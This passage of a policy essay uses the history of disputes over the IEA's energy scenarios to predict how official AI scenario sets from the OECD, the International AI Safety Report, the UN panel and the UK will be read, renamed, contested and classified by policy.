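Trump responded in May 2026 by posting that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The IPCC replied that it did not own the scenarios. Trump also didn't mention that the new set had lost its low pathways and so contains no route to 1.5 °C without a significant overshoot. OPEC had claimed vindication in much the same way when the CPS returned.

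Van Vuuren and colleagues named the seven new scenarios after their emissions, from "High" to "Very Low", and declined to give probabilities because researchers don't agree on how to estimate them. The "Medium" scenario assumes that governments keep their 2025 policies and leads to about 2.8 °C of warming, close to the 2.9 °C in the IEA's CPS. "Medium" is in the middle of the climate researchers' set, but the CPS is the warmest of the IEA's scenarios, none of which assumes that governments repeal existing laws. A reader who assumes that the middle scenario is the most likely will therefore expect more warming from the researchers' set than from the IEA's.

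## What the record predicts for an authoritative set of AI scenarios

No set of AI scenarios has the standing that the World Energy Outlook (WEO) has in energy, but several have official sponsors, and the IEA publishes one. They are recent enough that readers can use the WEO disputes to predict what will happen to them and later check the predictions.

### Which AI scenarios have official backing

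The strongest candidate for an authoritative set of AI scenarios is *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026), published by the OECD, the organization within which the IEA operates. Its four scenarios are Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates, each with some variations. The OECD defines them by what AI systems can do in 2030, using a capability scale that it still labels a beta version. Member governments fund the OECD and make most of its decisions by consensus, so the United States has leverage there, much as it does at the IEA.

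According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the scenarios also fed into the International AI Safety Report 2026. The Australian government's summary, *International AI safety report 2026*, lists similar paths to 2030, in which AI progress slows or levels off, continues, or speeds up. The report is part of a series of evidence reviews that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel, but the experts who wrote it had full discretion over the content. A government could therefore refuse to endorse the report, as the United States did after backing the previous year's edition, but could not veto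 a scenario.

The UN's scientific panel on AI has the support of the most governments. The General Assembly set it up in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United Nations reported that the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel's job is to assess existing research, which doesn't require it to write scenarios. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the work in its subtitle as an "evidence-based assessment". The panel could still give another body's scenarios more authority by relying on them.

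The IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, part of its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, addresses the narrower question of how much electricity data centres will use. It has a Base Case and three sensitivity cases called Lift-Off, High Efficiency and Headwinds. The cases differ in their assumptions about the efficiency of hardware and software, the uptake of AI and bottlenecks in the energy sector.

The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* is a national set of five scenarios, grouped by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030.

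| Set | Scenarios | Who pays or must consent | Government objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Progress Stalls, Slows, Continues, Accelerates | Member governments, mostly by consensus | None prominent |
| International AI Safety Report | Slower, continued or faster progress | Britain runs the secretariat, the authors control the content | The US declined to back the 2026 edition |
| UN scientific panel | None required by its mandate | The General Assembly appoints the members | The US and Paraguay voted against the appointments |
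| IEA, *Energy and AI* | Base Case, Lift-Off, High Efficiency, Headwinds | IEA members and donors | None prominent about these cases |
| UK government | Five, including Slow Burn | The British government | None prominent |

The OECD, the safety report and the British government all sort their scenarios mainly by how fast AI improves. None has a counterpart to the Current Policies Scenario (CPS), whose modellers start from a list of laws.

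### Six predictions

| Prediction | Pattern in the IEA disputes | Sign that it is coming true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers will adopt one scenario as the expected future | Officials and journalists read the main WEO scenario as a forecast despite the disclaimers | A permit, budget or law cites one scenario's figure without its condition | Users regularly cite several scenarios, or the condition |
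| A government will object once others use a scenario against its interests | The Republicans' campaign followed the pause in LNG approvals | The complaint names a decision that relied on the scenario | Governments object before anyone has used the scenarios, or ignore heavy use |
| Names will change before assumptions do | The IEA renamed its main scenario seven months after the investors' letter, while solar critics waited five years for new financing costs | A publisher renames a scenario and leaves its numbers alone | Names survive several editions of criticism |
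| Publishers will answer critics by adding scenarios | The IEA added the net zero scenario (NZE) and restored the CPS, but refused to delete the NZE | The set grows after a complaint | A publisher deletes a scenario on demand, or admits an error and changes the model |
| Each side will cite the past errors that suit it | Solar supporters and a free-market think tank used the same review of the WEO | Opponents draw opposite conclusions from one record | Critics agree in advance on what to score |
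| If a set sorts scenarios by policy, people will fight over which rules count | The dispute over the CPS and the Stated Policies Scenario (STEPS) | Complaints about how the publisher classified a particular law | Critics accept the classification and argue about something else |

### The default scenario

Coverage of the IEA's data-centre cases already supports the prediction that readers will adopt a default. In the Base Case, data centres use about 945 TWh of electricity in 2030. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to 'more than double' by 2030* did not mention the Base Case in its headline and referred to the agency's "predictions". An article on the website of the IET, a British engineering institution, similarly said that AI data centres' electricity use would triple by 2030. Latitude Media, in a report on AI and electricity demand, called one of the WEO's own scenarios the "base case".

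These readers had some excuse, because the name "Base Case" suggests that the other cases are exceptions, and the agency itself commented on how likely the cases were. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* said that bottlenecks were making the more aggressive scenarios less likely in the near term, though demand after 2030 could turn out higher. Growth has been strong so far. For demand to more than double between 2024 and 2030, it has to grow by at least 12% a year on average. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* puts growth in 2025 at 17%, but one year of data is too little to choose between the cases.

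The IEA's figures have also reached at least one official proceeding. The website of Quebec's energy regulator hosts a copy of the agency's 2026 follow-up, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (lead authors Spencer and Singh), among the documents filed in a case that year. The filing doesn't show that the regulator relied on the report.

All this evidence comes from an agency whose readers already treated its scenarios as forecasts. The OECD's four scenarios are a better test. Readers are most likely to treat Progress Continues as the default, because "business as usual" can mean continued progress and because both the safety report and the British set have a similar middle path.

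But it isn't obvious what "continues" means. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored AI forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that his own early numbers for a "continuation of trend" had been too low. One reason was that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Another was that the same trend can be extended by adding or by multiplying. If one model's score on a hard test has just risen from 2% to 4%, and another model scores 10% on a similar test, the next score is 12% if progress means adding two points and 20% if it means doubling. Modellers could publish either number under the name Progress Continues, and most readers wouldn't know that a choice had been made.

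### When governments object

The American record only partly fits the prediction about government objections. The United States voted against the UN panel's members five months before the panel issued its preliminary report, so it was not objecting to the panel's findings. An Associated Press report in Newsday described the Americans as "strongly objecting". In September 2026 President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI (Tangermann, 2026, *Trump Furious That Nobody Is Calling AI by His Dingbat New Name*).

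The United States objected to international bodies having authority over AI. It had helped found the IEA and attacked the World Energy Outlook only after decades of funding and quoting it, but it kept its distance from the UN's AI panel from the beginning. That leaves it with less leverage over the panel, because it can't threaten to withdraw support it never gave. The AI safety report came out without American backing in 2026, which suggests that a report whose authors control the content can survive the loss of a large sponsor.

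A dispute like the one over the NZE is therefore more likely at the OECD, because the United States is a member, the organization depends on consensus, and other official reports draw on its scenarios. The scenario most at risk is probably the one that American states or foreign governments use to justify regulating American companies. If the administration attacks the OECD's scenarios before anyone uses them that way, this prediction will have failed twice.

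### Names

Disputes over labels in AI are already under way. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, saying it would focus on risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, not bias or free speech. In June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the change as a break with censorship and regulation carried out in the name of national security. Both governments dropped the word "safety", but both institutes kept testing advanced models for dangerous abilities.

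Trump then tried to rename AI itself. Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, reported in September 2026 that official documents would have to use the new term. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, recounts that a reporter asked homeland security secretary Markwayne Mullin whether AI might be behind a nationwide halt to flights. Mullin corrected the reporter by saying, "We call it 'SI' around here, remember." In November Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory.

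The new name creates a practical problem for scenario writers. Researchers and companies usually use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in virtually every field, and some of them expect such an AI if progress accelerates. An American government document now uses the same word to cover today's chatbots. An international body would have to choose between the two meanings, and choosing the researchers' meaning would annoy the American government.

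The order has had limited success. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies still wrote "AI", and Tangermann reported that hardly anyone outside the president's circle used the new name. A government can apparently control the wording of its own press releases more easily than the words the public uses. The IEA had a similar experience when it warned readers not to call its scenarios business as usual.

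These cases concern institutions and a technology, so they show that governments care about labels but not yet that scenario names will change before assumptions do. A closer case comes from Britain, where the government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* called its slow-progress future "AI Disappoints" and the newer set has "Slow Burn" instead. The new name is closer to a plain description of the pace, whereas the old one implied that readers wanted faster progress. No public campaign seems to have prompted the change.

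Readers can misunderstand even an ordinary word. Narayanan and Kapoor used "normal" in the title of an influential essay, and readers took it as a claim that little would change. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they had to explain that they did not mean mundane or predictable.

### Adding scenarios

The prediction that publishers will add scenarios to satisfy critics has hardly been tested, since no publisher of AI scenarios has yet faced a sustained campaign about which scenarios it includes. The OECD's four scenarios already have variations. If a government complains that a possible future is missing, the OECD could turn a variation into a full scenario without changing the others, much as the IEA did with its first, partial net zero case.

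### Which errors people remember

The prediction about past errors has the best support so far. Todd found that almost everyone had expected AI to progress too slowly. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting political events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better, and only company leaders tended to be slightly too optimistic. The results look rather different when other forecasts are added to Todd's.

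| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath | Median forecast in a survey: 40% by the end of 2025 | About 41% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Cybench, a test of hacking skills | Median in the same survey: about 20 points too low for 2025 | 82% |
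| AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 researchers in 2024: about 2054 | 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

The survey results come from Epoch AI, a research group, which judged that the median forecasts for 2025 looked "pretty good" for the most part. Both defenders and critics of forecasters can accurately cite the same mathematics test. Defenders can point to the end of 2025, when the survey's median was almost exactly right, while those who think forecasters are hopelessly slow can point to September 2026, when models had scored nearly three times what Todd expected by December. The choice of forecaster also matters, because Todd's forecast was lower than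 the survey's even though it was for a date a year later.

People can use *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025, in the same way. A sceptic can say it was too fast, since Todd cites an estimate by its authors that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. But the largest AI company in the scenario had $38 billion in yearly revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic's real figure was about $65 billion, so a supporter can call it too cautious.

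Errors in the other direction are just as useful in politics. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), published on the conservative website Townhall, uses Geoffrey Hinton's failed prediction about radiologists' jobs to argue against alarm over AI. But a forecast about employment in one profession is poor evidence about how fast AI will improve. On Todd's figures, many forecasters were right about jobs but greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics.

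Todd published his own misses, including his estimate of a 7% chance of the breakthrough in mathematics by the end of 2027. That makes his scoring more credible than most, although he chose which forecasts to score after the results were known.

### Sorting AI rules by policy

No set of AI scenarios yet invites a fight over which policies it counts, but a future set could. Suppose a publisher decided in early December 2026 to write AI versions of the CPS and STEPS, both running to the end of 2030. The AI CPS would count only rules in law or in force, and the AI STEPS would add formal plans that governments are likely to carry out.

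The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, belong in the current scenario because they are in law, but their start dates have already moved. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for most uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review. Most of the duties had been due in August 2026, so the delay was 16 months. Those duties now apply for 37 months of the scenario, and a second delay of the same length would reduce that to 21. The IEA's rule would require the modellers to keep the law as it stands, even if they privately expected another delay. They could include a proposed delay in the stated scenario only if they thought it likely to pass, and opponents of the delay would then accuse them of encouraging it.

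The American testing framework is much harder to classify. In the executive order behind it, dated 2 June 2026, Trump called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers share advanced models with the government, and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market. On 26 June OpenAI restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration allowed a wider launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these events and concludes that the framework is "voluntary" in name only.

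*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, makes the same case. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress piece, so the two articles count as one opinion. The Center is a liberal think tank, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a group well to its right, had already described the order as establishing a de facto system of approval. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy".

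Just Security, which publishes legal analysis, made a respectable case for the other side. It argued that the administration could not lawfully create a mandatory system without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop one that lacked plausible legal authority. The framework is still unpublished, so modellers can't check which AI models it covers. On the evidence, "licensing" describes what developers faced in the summer of 2026 better than "voluntary" does. It's much less clear that the practice would survive a lawsuit or the next president, who takes office in January 2029, well before the scenario ends.

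The bills before Congress are not law, so they do not belong in the current scenario. Whether they belong in the stated one depends on how likely a modeller thinks they are to pass. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Under the MONITOR Act, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast AI capabilities grow, and that power alone could determine whether a scenario like Progress Accelerates was legal. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress approved it in June 2027, they would cover only the last two years of the scenario.

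A list of bill titles is not enough, because a bill's policy can change under the same title, as the FRONTIER Act's did within five months. According to the Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the July version had five original cosponsors from both parties and would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The revised December version leaves stronger state laws in place, and the Republican who led the original has not formally signed on.

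A publisher could use a mechanical test, such as counting every bill that has passed a committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that eleven bills had done so without reaching the House floor. The test would be easy to check, but it would exclude new bills like the MONITOR Act and include some with no future. All unfinished bills also lapse when the old Congress ends in early January 2027. A modeller working in December would therefore find several bills with poor prospects. By mid-January there would be hardly any bills, although their prospects might be better under a Democratic Congress.

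Six AI companies signed a White House accord in September and agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They are also supposed to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing an audit.

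| Rule, December 2026 | Following the text | Following practice or likelihood | Judgement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties | Current, from 2027 and 2028 | Current, perhaps with another delay in the stated scenario | Whether the EU will postpone them again |
| US testing framework | Current, as a voluntary programme | Current, as licensing | Whether to believe the order or the government's conduct |
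| Bills before Congress | Neither | Stated, if a modeller expects one to pass | Who will win in the next Congress, and whether Trump would sign |
| Company pledges | Neither | Stated, if the companies are likely to keep them | Whether a private promise is a policy |

The American case could also reverse the order of the scenarios. In the WEO, STEPS usually includes more climate policy than the CPS, because governments promise more than they have enacted. On AI, the US government says it has no licensing system but acts much as if it had one. A scenario based on its statements could therefore include less regulation than one based on its current practice, and readers who assumed that the "stated" scenario was the stricter one would be wrong.

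The classification would change how important the MONITOR Act looked. Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. The bill would change little against a baseline that already includes licensing, but it would look like a major new burden on the industry against one that treats the framework as voluntary. Both supporters and opponents would therefore have reason to lobby over the baseline before anyone had modelled the bill. Barrasso's staff made a similar complaint about the Clean Power Plan.

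The publisher would be taking a side whether it recorded the framework as licensing or as voluntary. Calling it licensing would contradict a member government about its own policy, and calling it voluntary would accept a description that analysts on both the left and the right reject. Publishing both versions is probably the best answer, though the publisher would then have four policy scenarios instead of two.

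### What a publisher could do about it

Publishing the inclusion rule is worthwhile because it lets critics check individual decisions. If the IEA had not described its rule, ACCR and Carbon Brief could not have listed laws and plans that the CPS left out. But the rule did not settle the borderline cases. A publisher of AI scenarios should therefore list all the government rules it counted and explain each doubtful one in a sentence. Even that would not help much with the American framework while the government keeps the text secret.

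Neutral names have worked poorly in the past, as with RCP8.5 and the IEA's Current Policies Scenario (CPS). The OECD's names at least describe the quantity that varies most between its scenarios. The OECD could improve the name "Progress Continues" by stating the assumed rate of progress in it or directly beneath it, so that critics have something specific to dispute.

The survival of the NZE suggests that having several funders better protects scenarios against deletion. It does less to prevent unwanted additions, such as the return of the CPS, and a wider group of funders includes more governments with interests to protect. The OECD would be safer if no single member paid enough to hurt it by leaving, but a rule like the safety report's, which gives authors control of the content, would probably help more.

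Leaving out a central scenario helps a little, judging by the headlines about WEO-2025. But the scenarios still have to appear in some order, and arranging four of them from slow to fast, as the OECD does, suggests that the most likely outcome is somewhere in the middle. That order would at least be harder to attack as a political choice, because the principle behind it is obvious.

Attaching probabilities is the most promising idea and the least tested. The IEA has never given numerical probabilities for its WEO scenarios, so its record can't show whether they would work. It does show what happens without them, which is that readers supply their own. Probabilities would also make a set possible to score. If a publisher gives an event a 7% chance and it happens, the usual penalty, called the Brier score, is

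(1 − 0.07)² ≈ 0.86,

compared with 0.25 for someone who had said 50%. A single event proves little, but over many events the scores would make it harder for critics to choose only the errors they liked.

Agreeing on probabilities for the scenarios is difficult. The climate researchers who replaced RCP8.5 declined to give any because they had no agreed method, and AI forecasters disagree at least as much. A government that disliked a scenario could also demand a lower probability instead of its removal, which outsiders would be less likely to notice. To avoid these problems, the publisher could have an independent panel of forecasters assign the probabilities after the scenarios are finished, and publish the spread of their answers. It could then defend the scenarios without also having to defend the probabilities.

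A disclaimer is easy to add, and the UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios* states in its page footers that it is not government policy. Judging by the IEA's experience, few readers will take much notice.

### Where the analogy is weak

The biggest difference is that the WEO became authoritative over decades, with its own model and data that governments and companies used for other purposes, while the OECD's scenarios are a single publication so far. If nobody updates them, they may be forgotten, and none of the predictions about disputes would apply.

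Energy also has agreed units. People argued about how many barrels of oil the world would use, but they could check forecasts against measured consumption. AI capability has no such unit, and the OECD's scale is still provisional, so publishers of AI scenarios may find it easier to claim afterwards that they were right. But AI forecasts can be proved wrong sooner. The IEA's projections for 2030 took more than a decade to test, while models reached a FrontierMath score that Todd had expected around 2030 more than three years early.

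Interests in AI scenarios are also more mixed than interests in energy scenarios. An oil producer nearly always wants to see high oil demand. An AI company might welcome a scenario of rapid progress because it attracts investors, but also fear that it will encourage regulators. A government worried about falling behind China could like the same scenario for one purpose and dislike it for another. Coalitions over AI scenarios may therefore be less stable than those over the WEO, and it is harder to predict which scenario Washington would want to delete.
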